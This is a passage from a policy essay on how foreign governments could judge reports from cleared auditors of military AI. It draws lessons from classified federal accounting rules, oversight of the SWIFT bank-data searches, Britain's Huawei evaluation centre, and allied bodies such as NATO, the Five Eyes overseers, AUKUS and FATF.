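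The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, announced its 17th consecutive clean audit in a press release that gave no figures from the accounts (NRO 2025). According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026), the Pentagon also expects "improved opinions" in February on the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, both in classified reports. The Pentagon is the auditors' client, and it made this prediction publicly three months before they are due to report.

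For these agencies, the public learns at most the agency's name and the type of opinion it received. An adversary might learn about as much from a cleared auditor of military AI. That could still be useful if the auditor had a record of sometimes refusing to approve, and if an outside rule made every result public. Without such a rule, the inspected state could publish only its successes.

The working papers stay private too. Auditors gave the Pentagon 2,485 notices of specific problems in 2025, and the inspector general's office generally does not post them. Unlike Congress, a rival government can't ask to see more, so it has no way to judge whether the auditors were strict or lenient in a particular opinion.

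### When the published accounts may be wrong on purpose

A cleared auditor may know that a public document is inaccurate and still be unable to say so. American accounting rules have allowed this since 2018, when the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which writes accounting rules for US agencies, issued *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56* (SFFAS 56). In 2016, while preparing for its first full audit, the Pentagon had warned FASAB that ordinary rules would expose secrets, and the board issued the standard in response.

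SFFAS 56 lets an agency change its published statements in three ways to protect classified information:

- It may move money from one line to another without explanation, or leave out required disclosures, as long as its overall results stay the same. An agency that spent $10 billion on ships and $2 billion on a secret satellite could report $12 billion for ships.
- It may leave an organization out of its own accounts and put it in another agency's, even if that changes the totals.
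- It may make any other changes that the Board permits in separate "Interpretations", which may be secret and may also let totals change.

The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB) issued its first secret interpretation in March 2019. The public can read only a summary and a flow chart, in *Interpretation of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 8* (2019). The full text is available only to people with clearances and a need to know, according to FASAB's project history, *Classified Activities*.

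Every agency has to print the same notice that the rules allow such changes, and no agency may reveal whether it has made any. The agency is supposed to tell its cleared auditor whether and how it used the standard, and it must follow the ordinary rules in its classified accounts. But the altered public version also counts as following accepted accounting principles, so an auditor could give it a clean opinion without breaking any rule.

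The Pentagon's inspector general strongly objected to the approach, calling it an "arbitrary method of reporting accounting information" in comments quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Financial Accounts May Be "Modified" to Shield Classified Programs*. The office doubted that including summary figures would necessarily reveal secrets. It also asked the Board to clarify whether agencies could enter false amounts to mislead readers, which it thought no accounting rule should permit.

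The accounting firm Kearney & Company wanted secret agencies to follow the same accounting principles as everyone else. It said an agency should black out a secret figure or classify the whole statement, so that readers would not rely on a wrong number. The CIA disagreed, saying that protecting secrets "takes precedence over financial statements".

The Board replied that the alternatives might not always protect secrets. Without the standard, agencies might have to classify their entire statements, and then much of the government-wide accounts as well. Some respondents had suggested as a compromise that agencies disclose that they had made changes without describing them. The Board rejected this too, because readers could then work out which agencies had something to hide and in which years they began hiding it. It also dropped a proposed rule on the records agencies must keep to support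 their changes, saying that other accounting standards did not go into such detail.

I think the Board has a reasonable case for American readers, because members of Congress can obtain the true accounts and ordinary readers get a published statement with roughly the right totals. Critics were not persuaded. Government Executive's *Accounting Board Sides with Secrecy Hawks on Classified Defense Spending* (2018) quotes a veteran budget specialist's complaint that CIA spending inside the Pentagon budget was still there "but we can't find it anymore". The practice predates the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accounting Board Okays Deceptive Budget Practices* describes a secret eavesdropping program that the Department of Health and Human Services supposedly sponsored, though two spy agencies were behind it.

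A similar rule would ruin a report on military AI for an adversary. If the auditor reported that 40 systems had passed review, the adversary could not tell whether that was accurate or whether the state had altered the report to hide three more, because the auditor's signature would appear either way. Kearney's solution suits an attester much better. The adversary learns less than it wants from a report with visible gaps, but it can believe the rest. The Board's worry about gaps applies here too, since a blacked-out row in a list of weapons shows that a weapon exists. The attester could reduce that problem by reporting only on the whole set, in a form that both governments had fixed in advance.

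Kearney could still get secret work after its objection. Seven years later, it carried out the National Reconnaissance Office's 17th clean audit, under contract to that agency's inspector general. This is only one case, but it suggests a firm can criticize the rules in public and keep its access.

### The people already inside

AI companies have begun to place their own cleared staff near classified systems. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon to supply models for classified networks. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company will run the models only from the cloud, operate its own safety software and keep cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". It expects this to let it verify independently that nobody uses its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for making high-stakes automated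 decisions.

These employees may see things that a visiting auditor would miss. They work with the system as people use it, and they can update the software that flags forbidden requests. An auditor who arrives once a year has to reconstruct how the system was used from logs. But OpenAI's staff see only OpenAI's models, and the Pentagon has agreements with seven other companies. A request that one supplier's software blocks might go to another's. OpenAI also wouldn't necessarily know what happened after an answer left its cloud, such as whether an officer checked a target before approving the strike.

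The contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract fixes those laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not weaken it. But Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites, allows reviews to be waived, so OpenAI's staff could see a weapon go ahead unreviewed and correctly report no breach.

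An adversary would have more basic doubts about the staff's position. They work for OpenAI, which the Pentagon pays, and they would partly be checking whether their own employer's safeguards work. OpenAI's stated remedy for a violation is to terminate the contract, as with any other customer. The company has described no channel for reporting a violation to another government, and secrecy agreements would forbid its staff to pass on classified details.

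Each further month of service might be a faint signal that OpenAI had found nothing intolerable, since a public termination would be visible abroad, but I wouldn't put much weight on it. Suppliers drop contracts for many reasons, and they have strong reasons to keep this one. When OpenAI signed, its rival Anthropic had failed to agree terms with the Pentagon over similar limits, and OpenAI was publicly arguing against labeling Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

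A 2026 proposal would have federally funded research centers assess how AI models perform on classified benchmarks (standard tests). Outside organizations run these centers, which include parts of RAND and MITRE, under long-term agreements with the government. The centers already hold clearances, employ technical specialists and have no AI model to sell, so they are better placed than a supplier to report that a model failed.

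However, a research center would have even less independence from the inspected state than an accounting firm. An accounting firm with clients such as banks and manufacturers could survive losing the Pentagon's business, but a center that depends on federal money might not survive losing its sponsor. The center's test scores could be very useful to American commanders deciding whether to trust a model, but a rival government would see only a Pentagon-funded organization's conclusion and could not read the test questions behind it.

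## What happened when governments relied on reviewers of another country's secrets?

In 2006 European regulators decided that an American contractor's audit of a secret American program was not good enough. Over the next four years the two sides tried using a judge, a police agency and a team of resident overseers instead. The program did much the same thing throughout, so the changes in reviewer give a rough idea of what a foreign government wants from an attester. We can't infer from them how an enemy would have behaved, because the United States and the European Union are partners and both wanted to catch terrorists. The same limit applies to the EU's later reliance on an American privacy board. Britain's inspection of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei is closer to a case involving rivals, although Huawei is a supplier and not a government.

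### The contractor who checked the bank searches

Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury set up the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. It ordered SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over messages stored at its American data center. The messages name the payer and the payee. SWIFT carried about 12 million of them a day, according to *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006) by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of data protection regulators from the EU's member states. The data went into a "black box" owned by the US government, where the Treasury searched it. SWIFT told the regulators it had complied with 64 Treasury orders. Newspapers revealed the program in June 2006.

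The Treasury held records on many people it had no reason to suspect, and the European Parliament worried that someone might use those records for industrial espionage. The Treasury answered that its analysts searched only for people with a link to terrorism. Its log of searches was secret, and as with a strike log, an outsider would want to know whether every search in it was proper and whether the log was complete.

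SWIFT's own officials had also worried about abuse. From about 2003, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton audited the program, reading search records to confirm that the searches were appropriate. When the program became public, its defenders cited this audit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the campaign group Privacy International replied with a memo, *Booz Allen Not An Independent Check On SWIFT Surveillance* (2006). They wrote it at the request of European regulators, according to the ACLU's *Booz Allen's Extensive Ties to Government Raise More Questions About SWIFT Surveillance*.

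According to the memo, Booz Allen depended heavily on the government whose conduct it was checking. The firm ranked ninth among federal information technology contractors in 2006, with $1.59 billion in such contracts, including $932 million for defense. It employed about 1,000 former military and intelligence officers, including a former director of the National Security Agency and a former director of the CIA. It had won 13 contracts on Total Information Awareness, a controversial surveillance program. Its executives had publicly argued that private companies should pass more information to the government.

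The memo does not identify a single search that Booz Allen wrongly approved. Finding one would have been nearly impossible because the logs were secret, so the memo's argument rests entirely on the firm's circumstances. The problem was Booz Allen's other government work, which presumably paid much more than this one audit.

The regulators drew the same conclusion. "We don't see such independent supervision under the current situation," their chairman, Peter Schaar, told The New York Times (2006), adding that an outside auditor from Europe should come in. He did not plan to ask for the program to stop, according to JURIST's *EU panel chief doubts legality of US financial transactions monitoring program* (2006). That November, the Article 29 Working Party found in a formal opinion that SWIFT's controls "in no way replace" the scrutiny public data protection authorities could have provided.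 On that view, even a firm with no American contracts might not have satisfied the regulators, because they wanted a public body with legal powers.

### A judge of Europe's choosing

In June 2007 the Treasury gave the EU written commitments about how it would use the data. It also let the European Commission, the EU's executive, appoint an "eminent European person" to check that the Treasury was keeping them. The Commission invited suggestions from all 27 member states, received names from eight, and chose Jean-Louis Bruguière, a French judge well known for his work against terrorism. The terms of the post forbade him to take instructions from anyone.

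Bruguière (2008), in *Summary of the First Annual Report*, describes three trips to Washington. He watched analysts extract data and visited the sites that housed the system. He interviewed SWIFT's internal and external auditors and the "scrutineers" SWIFT employed to check that each search had a proper link to terrorism. He also gave the Treasury a random set of dates going back to early 2002, and it produced detailed logs of searches from those dates. The logs included the reason recorded at the time, the data extracted and what the analysts did next.

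Bruguière's access was much better than anything the public had from Booz Allen's audit, and he picked the dates himself. But the Treasury supplied the logs, and the published summary does not describe any test for searches missing from them. He concluded that the Treasury had been "vigilant from the outset" in respecting the safeguards, and found no systemic problem. He also made recommendations, but the summary does not list them.

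The judge also assessed how useful the program was and concluded that it must continue. He had to consider its usefulness, since judging whether an intrusion is proportionate requires knowing what it achieves. But this put him in the position of Kydd's mediator who wants an agreement to survive. The Commission had picked him partly for his knowledge of security matters. A clean report from a privacy regulator, who would be inclined to find fault, would have been more surprising and therefore more persuasive.

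According to Swift's *Eminent European person confirms UST controls and safeguards*, the Commission accepted his findings and presented them to a committee of the European Parliament in February 2009. A year later the Parliament refused its consent to the first version of a binding EU–US agreement on the program. It had several motives, including a wish to use powers it had gained only weeks earlier under the Lisbon Treaty, so the vote was hardly a rejection of the judge's findings. Still, a favorable report from a European with access to the logs had not been enough to secure the Parliament's consent.

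### Overseers who could say no

The Parliament approved a revised agreement in July 2010. It requires Europol, the EU's police agency, to verify each American request for data before SWIFT may release anything. It also provides for overseers, including one appointed by the Commission, who watch the searches of the data.

The United States had a practical reason to accept this. Until the end of 2009, SWIFT kept identical copies of its messages in Europe and America, so the Treasury could obtain European data with an American order. On January 1, 2010, SWIFT split its system into a European zone and an American one, and the Treasury needed Europe's cooperation to keep getting the European messages. The Europeans could trade that cooperation for better access. Similarly, a government that wanted to inspect a rival's military AI would probably have to let the rival inspect its own military AI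 in return.

The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) describes how the checks worked between December 2018 and November 2021. Analysts had to enter the suspect's link to terrorism before running a search. Three full-time overseers appointed by SWIFT worked alongside the Commission's. All of them could review searches in real time or afterward, demand more justification, and block any search that appeared to break the rules. The Treasury did not pass on results until the overseers had finished their review.

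In those three years the overseers checked all 29,807 searches, questioned 697 of them and blocked 114. The 114 refusals are valuable evidence that the overseers were not approving searches without scrutiny, but they don't show how strict the overseers were, because no outsider knows how many searches deserved blocking. All 114 had search terms that the overseers considered too broad, and the report mentions none with a forbidden purpose. Perhaps no analyst had one, or an analyst who did invented a plausible link to terrorism that the overseers could not disprove.

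The figures work out to a manageable workload of about 40 searches per working day, or roughly ten for each of the four overseers. At the targeting pace Kane and Chaudhry report from the start of the Iran campaign, there would be as many decisions in a month as there were searches in total. A commander would also never let a foreign official hold up strikes, so an attester of military AI could only read the log afterward, without the power that made the SWIFT overseers' objections visible and immediate.

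Besides the overseers, SWIFT employed auditors who monitored data security daily and checked that the Treasury deleted unused records within five years. In September 2020 the Treasury discovered that it had kept a copy of some raw data past the limit, and told the auditors. The auditors watched the deletion a week later and asked for extra monitoring. Analysts had never been able to search the copy, so little harm resulted. The Treasury deserves credit for reporting the mistake, but staff had made the copy while auditors looked on, which shows that auditors can miss a problem even when they are present.

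### How much the visiting team could check

Every few years a European team also reviewed the whole arrangement. The 2022 team, two Commission officials and two data protection specialists, spent a day at Europol and two days in Washington. They chose 20 searches at random and found no violations, though a sample that small could easily miss rare violations. The Treasury withheld some details of those searches because investigations were under way.

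The team had also sent its selection to Washington before it traveled, so the Treasury knew which files the visitors would open, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who faced unannounced back-checks. The overseers had already examined the same searches, which reduces the risk of tampering, but the visitors could not rule it out. Because most of the visitors had taken part in the previous review, they spent the time reviewing documents instead of revisiting the overseers' offices or watching a demonstration.

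All the reviewers signed secrecy agreements that exposed them to civil or criminal penalties, and they could read certain papers only at the Treasury. The Treasury read their report before publication to identify anything classified or sensitive. The European Commission says that none of this hampered the work and that the report includes every issue the team identified. Readers have to take that on trust, since only people who saw the report both before and after the Treasury's review know what the Treasury asked the team to remove.

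The Treasury would say only that the volume of messages it received had been "slightly higher" than before, because it feared that an exact figure would help terrorists work out which kinds of message and which regions it was watching. The public therefore knows how many searches analysts ran, but not how many people's records they searched.

An adversary reading such a report would look for signs of how strict the review team was, and this one shows both strictness and leniency. The team complained in the report that it had received no assurance that the Treasury would ever delete messages that analysts had opened for a few seconds and never used, and it asked for better procedures. It was more lenient elsewhere. Individuals have a right to ask whether the Treasury has mishandled their data, but nobody had made such a request, and the team wrote that it therefore could not assess the process.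 It still concluded that the procedures appeared to "function efficiently". The main text also states that the Treasury responded to all 508 European requests for searches, but in answers printed in an annex, the Treasury gave a figure of 464 and explained that the other 44 lacked enough evidence of a link to terrorism to process.

These are small slips, and none suggests that anyone hid a violation. But the European side had reasons to be satisfied. Almost half of the leads from all the searches went to Europol. *The Latest Skirmish in the Transatlantic Data Wars* (Propp, 2020) cites an American review which found that more than 40 percent of the searches over an earlier three-year period were on behalf of EU governments or Europol. The service was fast and cost Europe nothing. A damning report would have endangered a program that European police relied on, whereas a rival government reading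 about an enemy's targeting system would have no such reason to be satisfied.

Europol was in the most awkward position because it both verified the American requests and received the results. It verified all 33 requests made in the review period, taking two days on average, and never needed to ask for further information. That could mean either that the requests were good or that Europol was lenient. It did at least have material to examine, since the requests averaged 136 pages. The European Commission says the supporting material had grown partly because Europol had asked for more.

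Much less was written down at first. Europol's data protection supervisors reported in 2011 that Europol had approved the first requests partly because of oral briefings from the Treasury, which had told Europol's staff not to take notes. The supervisors could not say whether the approvals were justified, because they did not know what the staff had heard. In effect, Europol had become a messenger of the kind Fey and Ramsay describe, repeating what one side had told it.

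The same supervisors later wrote a report on another inspection of Europol's role, and a member of the European Parliament asked to see it. Europol refused because the United States objected. One European body had written the report about another, but it contained American information, so originator control gave the United States a veto. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, asked to read the report herself to judge the refusal, and the United States would not allow that either. She closed the case in 2014 without having seen it.

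The two sides agreed to hold their next joint review in early 2024. No report from it appears to be public.

Some regulators remained unhappy with the program even with all these checks in place. In December 2020 Andrea Jelinek, who chaired the successor to the Article 29 Working Party, called the storage of data for up to five years "very problematic" and asked for a review of the whole agreement. As Propp describes her letter, she objected to the scale of the transfers and the length of storage, both of which the agreement allows. The dispute in 2006 had been partly about whether anyone independent was checking the searches, but by 2020 it was mostly about whether the rules were good. The resident overseers are the most likely reason for the change, since they saw every search and sometimes refused one, and one of them owed the post to the Commission. After a clean report on military AI,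 a rival might likewise accept that every system went before a review board but still object to what the board approved.

### Huawei paid the inspectors and Britain vetted them

British telephone companies began buying Huawei's equipment in the mid-2000s, and the British government feared that China might use it to spy on or disrupt the network. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists examine its products and their source code. Huawei owns the center and pays the staff, but they must hold Developed Vetting, a British clearance for people who regularly see top secret material. The government's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, guides their work.

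Huawei funds the center, but the government that needs convincing decides who is trustworthy enough to do the job. A cleared American auditor, by contrast, depends on the inspected party for both money and access.

In 2013 the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei's employees at the center were in effect policing Huawei. The government responded by setting up an oversight board, chaired by a senior GCHQ official, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair and members from government departments and telephone companies. The board publishes an annual report. It also had the accounting firm Ernst & Young audit whether the center could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and the auditors found that it could.

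The board's early reports were reassuring, but in 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance that Britain was managing the risks. Its 2019 report described serious and systematic defects in how Huawei wrote software. The center's engineers had found many old and insecure components, including dozens of copies of one encryption library, in several versions, in a single product. The British authorities attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

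The center often could not be sure that the source code it had studied was the code running in Britain. Telephone networks run a compiled version, which a machine translates from the source code. To confirm that the two match, an inspector has to repeat the translation and get the same result, and Huawei's process for building its software was often too untidy for that. An attester who tested a targeting model would need similar proof that the armed forces had deployed the same version.

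The critical reports made the center more believable to people who had doubted it. Staff on Huawei's payroll had exposed embarrassing faults, and a board with a Huawei executive as deputy chair had published them. British readers seem to have cared more about who picked and vetted the inspectors than about who paid them. A reader in Beijing might distrust the reports because of that vetting, since the staff needed British clearances to keep their jobs and so had a motive to please GCHQ. But Huawei did not dismiss the findings, and it promised to spend $2 billion on improving its software.

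Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G network because it expected its inspections to become less reliable, although the center had never reported finding a Chinese back door. In January 2020 the government still planned to let the company supply a limited share of the network. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and that they could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

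Huawei accepted this scrutiny because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain and the government could shut it out of the market. A defense ministry has no such commercial reason to accept inspection. British operators also had the equipment and could compare it with what the center had examined. A rival government will not have a copy of the inspected state's targeting system, so it cannot make that comparison.

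### A board that a president could empty

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a small American agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. It has five seats, and no more than three may go to one party. It advises the president and Congress, but Europeans have also relied on it because it can see classified material that they can't.

The board finished its review of the SWIFT program in November 2020. According to the European Commission, the board called the program thoughtfully designed, said that it appropriately protected privacy, and made four nonbinding recommendations, including written guidance for users. Propp writes that the board's oversight was already well respected in Brussels. But its chairman, Adam Klein, accompanied the review with a pointed public statement about how much Europe gained from the program, and Jelinek's critical letter followed two weeks later.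 The favorable review did not satisfy the European regulators, and Klein's defense of the program may have made him seem less neutral.

The EU soon came to depend on the board for something much larger, the transfer of personal data to American companies. In July 2020 the EU's highest court had struck down the main legal arrangement for these transfers, partly because Europeans had no independent court to turn to if American intelligence agencies misused their data. The Commission approved a replacement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. It relied on new American safeguards and a new Data Protection Review Court, and it cited the board as one of the bodies that would check whether the intelligence agencies complied. The board was also to review the complaints process each year.

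In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. That left one member, too few for the board to issue reports in its own name. The government being inspected had dismissed most of the people who wrote the board's earlier reports, although nobody had shown that those reports were wrong.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, had already asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's approval of the framework. He argued, among other things, that the new review court was not independent of the American executive. The General Court dismissed the case in September 2025. It examined the law and the facts as they stood when the Commission approved the framework in July 2023, so the removals 18 months later could not change the outcome. The judges noted that the Commission must keep monitoring American practice and can suspend, amend or repeal its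 approval if the protections weaken. Latombe appealed to the EU's highest court that October.

An adversary deciding what to believe today should consider later events, even though a court reviewing an old decision may have good reason to ignore them. How much of the board's past work it should discount depends on what the members expected when they did that work. In 2020 a member who criticized an intelligence program had little reason to fear dismissal, so the report on the SWIFT searches should lose little of its value. A member appointed after January 2025 knows that three earlier members were dismissed. A clean report from a rebuilt board would therefore be weaker evidence, even if the board had the same legal powers and access and its members were equally honest.

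The Commission could accept the risk of leaving the framework in place while the board had almost no members. Thousands of companies depended on the data transfers, the review court still existed, and a mistake would mean some loss of privacy for Europeans. A rival relying on a similar board to vouch for the control of targeting AI would risk much more, and could reasonably stop believing the board's reports on the day its members were dismissed.

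## Could allied governments review each other's military AI?

Close allies of the United States start with more access than the European overseers of the SWIFT searches, who had to bargain for theirs. Many allied officers hold clearances and share intelligence with American colleagues, and some have begun to exchange AI models with them. A team of allied officials might therefore examine a targeting system that the Pentagon would never show to a Chinese inspector.

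European governments already accept a common inspectorate, Euratom, for civilian nuclear material, but nothing similar exists for military AI. Allies discuss AI or the oversight of intelligence in several bodies, but as far as public documents show, none of these bodies lets one country examine another's secret oversight records.

### NATO's review board

In its first AI strategy, in 2021, NATO adopted six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The alliance then created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice.

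Despite the board's name, its founding document, which NATO has published, mentions no power to inspect a member country's AI. Each country nominates one person, who may come from government, academia, business or civil society. Within NATO's own bodies, the people who run AI projects periodically assess their own compliance. Member countries, whose armed forces own nearly all the weapons, may use the board's toolkits or ignore them. The board must avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI. An adversary would learn almost nothing about a member's oversight from that member's seat on the board.

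The board's main product was supposed to be a certification standard. Work on it began in February 2023, and NATO (2023) said it was due by the end of that year. It was to be a process standard, so a certificate would not have guaranteed how a system would behave in combat.

A NATO presentation from May 2024 still listed the board and its aims (NATO, 2024). But the public summary of the revised AI strategy that NATO adopted that year mentions neither the board nor a finished standard, and describes recommendations on testing and certification as still to be developed. In *Encoded Bias*, a 2026 commentary for the NATO Association of Canada, McDermid also treats the certification framework as unfinished. NATO appears to have published no completed standard, and nothing from the board in 2025 or 2026. The board may have been working in private, but an adversary couldn't take that work into account.

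McDermid also describes a 2026 paper from NATO's science organization that proposes a systematic way to score AI systems against the six principles. A common scoring method would help reviewers from different countries compare their findings, but NATO would still need to find countries willing to let foreign reviewers score their systems.

### Overseers who mostly compare methods

The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) share more intelligence than almost any other group of states. Their Intelligence Oversight and Review Council brings together the inspectors general, commissioners and review agencies that oversee the five countries' intelligence agencies. Its members hold clearances and have legal powers in their own countries, so they have the right experience for an allied review.

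The Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (2024) published its original charter, which was not legally binding and set up a forum that any member could leave at any time. Agreements between the intelligence agencies might affect what the overseers could tell each other, which could give the agencies under review a say in what their reviewers discussed.

At their November 2024 meeting in Australia, the members judged joint inspections "currently infeasible", according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *2024 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council* (2025). They were open to coordinated inspections with shared results, and wanted each member to keep its independence. The American and British delegates said they probably could not even lend staff to other members for another 12 to 24 months. The membership also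 changes. The meeting summary lists four of the American speakers as former inspectors general, so their foreign counterparts would have had to build trust with their successors.

Coordinated inspections could still be useful. If five overseers asked the same question about a shared system in the same month, an odd answer from one country would stand out. But that country's overseer would have to decide whether to tell the others.

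Members of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council compared their national approaches to AI at its October 2025 meeting in London. Australia's inspector-general described an inquiry into how Australian agencies use AI, and the British office explained how it gathers information about AI use by the authorities it oversees. Canada's review agency, NSIRA, has a similar project, the *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025). In each case, the country was examining its own use of AI rather than an ally's.

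The oversight bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland went a little further in a project that began in 2015. Each investigated how its own country's services exchanged data about foreign terrorist fighters. They worked at roughly the same time and met regularly to compare methods and conclusions. Their joint statement, the EOS Committee's *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services* (2018), reports that they exchanged no classified information and that none of them had an explicit legal basis for doing so. They often could not discuss matters that all five already knew, such as the contents of agreements between their services.

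If the Norwegian service sent a file to the Danish one, Norway's overseer could check whether the service had sent it properly, and Denmark's could check what happened after it arrived. But the two overseers could not compare the accounts the services had given them. An allied review of military AI would face the same difficulty wherever one country supplies the intelligence and another selects the target.

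The five bodies proposed that once two services had exchanged a piece of information, their overseers should be able to discuss it too. This seems a small concession, since the secret would already have crossed the border. The group has since grown to nine bodies from eight countries, and Committee R/I's *International cooperation between oversight bodies* dates Canada's entry to November 2025. That month, seven years after the proposal, the Intelligence Oversight Working Group (2025) adopted a charter, which is also nonbinding. Under it, sharing may still depend on agreements between the services, which could therefore limit what their overseers tell each other.

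### Allies who test each other's machines

AUKUS, the defense pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, gives its members much closer contact with one another's technology. In the first AUKUS trial of AI, at a British airfield in 2023, the three countries swapped AI models between their drones and retrained models during flight, according to AuManufacturing's *Defence AI autonomous system trial the first under AUKUS*. By 2024 they were combining algorithms to help detect targets and support decisions (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). In another trial, participants looked for weaknesses in robotic vehicles and their sensors and tried to fix them, according to Defense Advancement's *AI & Autonomy Collaboration Advanced by AUKUS Trial*.

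The work has since moved closer to combat. In a 2025 exercise, personnel from the three countries used AI on air, land and sea vehicles in simulated strike missions, according to the Australian Department of Defence. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes as they look ahead* (2026) describes plans for 2026, including a shared environment for simulating real operations and a common baseline for autonomous equipment.

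These trials can show how a model behaves. If three countries run it through the same simulated strait, each can see where it fails. But the published accounts cover whether the machines work and whether they work together, and do not mention anyone checking whether a partner's review board had met or whether an officer had authority to approve a strike. The partners also have good reason to keep any weaknesses they find secret from an adversary.

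### How originator control stops a reviewer

Under originator control, a state that receives secret information may pass it on only if the state that supplied it agrees. According to *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*, a text from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, the rule protects sources and helps partners trust one another. It also prevents a single report from being passed on so many times that it comes back looking like independent confirmation of itself.

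The rule can stop a reviewer at two points. A Norwegian expert in Washington might ask why a targeting system selected a particular building, and the file might contain a message that Australia intercepted. American officials cannot show the message to the Norwegian without Australia's consent. If Australia refuses, the reviewer sees that the board approved the target but not the evidence it relied on. If a file contains intelligence from four partners and each independently consents 90% of the time, the reviewer will see the complete file in only about 66% of cases. Partners would probably refuse most often when the operations were most sensitive.

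The second obstacle is that the expert goes home with notes containing American secrets, so Norway needs American permission to publish them or show them to another ally. The United States can withhold that permission even from a senior European watchdog, as the Ombudsman learned when she tried to read the report on Europol. Instead of disputing a bad finding, the inspected state could refuse to release the information behind it.

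The EU agency's *Surveillance by intelligence services* explains that national laws often do not mention oversight of international intelligence cooperation. Some countries take this silence to mean their overseers may examine shared intelligence, while others read it together with originator control as a ban. A reviewer from one of the stricter countries might be unable to inspect even the foreign intelligence that their own government holds.

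Allies could reduce the problem by agreeing before the review that a supplier may block the release of its evidence but not of the final rating. Each partner could also consent in advance to cleared reviewers reading its material on site. If a partner still refused, the reviewers could publish the share of files they could not read in full.

### Borrowing a procedure from money-laundering inspections

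The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and its members evaluate one another. The procedures that FATF (2022) drafted for the current round of evaluations are detailed enough to adapt. The right-hand column of the table below is a hypothetical version for military AI.

| Step | In a FATF evaluation | In an allied review of military AI |
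|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The country describes its laws and how they have changed; other members describe their experience of working with it | The inspected state lists its AI systems, rules and waivers; allies report which systems they have seen it use |
| Visit | Five or six experts, mostly from other member countries, spend 13 to 16 working days there | Cleared foreign experts choose strike logs at random and interview officers |
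| Draft | The country comments on two drafts, and reviewers from other countries check the second | Allied reviewers who did not make the visit check the draft on a classified network |
| Challenge | All members receive the revised draft six weeks before a meeting at which they can dispute it | Allied governments dispute it in a closed session |
| Rating | FATF publishes the report and its ratings | The allies publish ratings on a scale they fixed in advance, without the evidence |

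Questions to other members could help reviewers check whether the state's list of systems is complete, which is the hardest claim to verify. The state might omit a targeting program that an allied crew had seen during an exercise. FATF shows all comments from other members to the country under evaluation, so under the same rule an ally would have to be willing to contradict the inspected state openly. Reviewers of military AI might get better answers if they kept their sources confidential.

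During the visit, the FATF team can ask to meet private firms without government officials in the room. It also gives the country a written summary of its main findings at the closing meeting. Anyone who later softened the report would have to depart from a summary that both sides already had.

The country under review can dispute the drafts, but the full membership decides the final wording. The membership can order changes only by consensus, so one friendly government cannot weaken a draft on its own. FATF owns the final report, which leaves out confidential material. Confidential documents can be released only if the country, FATF and, where relevant, the originator all agree. Allies reviewing military AI could copy this arrangement.

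The procedure would need to be harder to cheat. FATF expects a country to show that it complies, and the assessors rely largely on documents and statistics the country provides, sometimes with passages blacked out. That is reasonable when the main worry is weak enforcement. But a defense ministry might be hiding a program, so allied reviewers would have to choose their own samples and search beyond the documents it supplied.

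A FATF evaluation is also slow. The team that assessed Belgium visited in January and February 2025, and the report appeared that December, according to FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025). In those ten months, a military adopting new models as fast as the Pentagon plans to could replace the model under review several times.

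FATF ratings have force because others act on them. Banks increasingly use them to judge risk, as FinIntegrity explains, and may run extra checks on customers in badly rated countries or stop serving them. Local firms then press their government to improve. Banks won't penalize a military for poor AI oversight, but allies could create a comparable penalty by refusing to connect their own forces to a badly rated system. They would then lose the use of that system too.

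### Would an ally publish what it found?

Allies have a strong reason to look for faults in each other's AI. If an American system mistook a British vehicle for an enemy one, British soldiers could die. AUKUS forces have taken remote control of one another's uncrewed vehicles, so a fault in one country's software can affect all three. Reviewers from these countries would also know the equipment far better than an accounting firm or a visiting judge.

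This is a good reason to expect honest reviews in private. Allies have less reason to publish a bad result, because they can get the fault fixed without telling the adversary. Suppose allied reviewers were as good as the strict attester described earlier and caught 80 of every 100 cheating states. If they kept half of those discoveries private and signed clean reports anyway, they would publicly clear 60 of the 100. A clean report would then raise an adversary's belief in compliance from 50% to about 61%, compared with 83% if the reviewers always published what they found. A clean report would still raise it to 83% if they issued no report in those 40 cases, so reviewers need the right to leave without signing anything.

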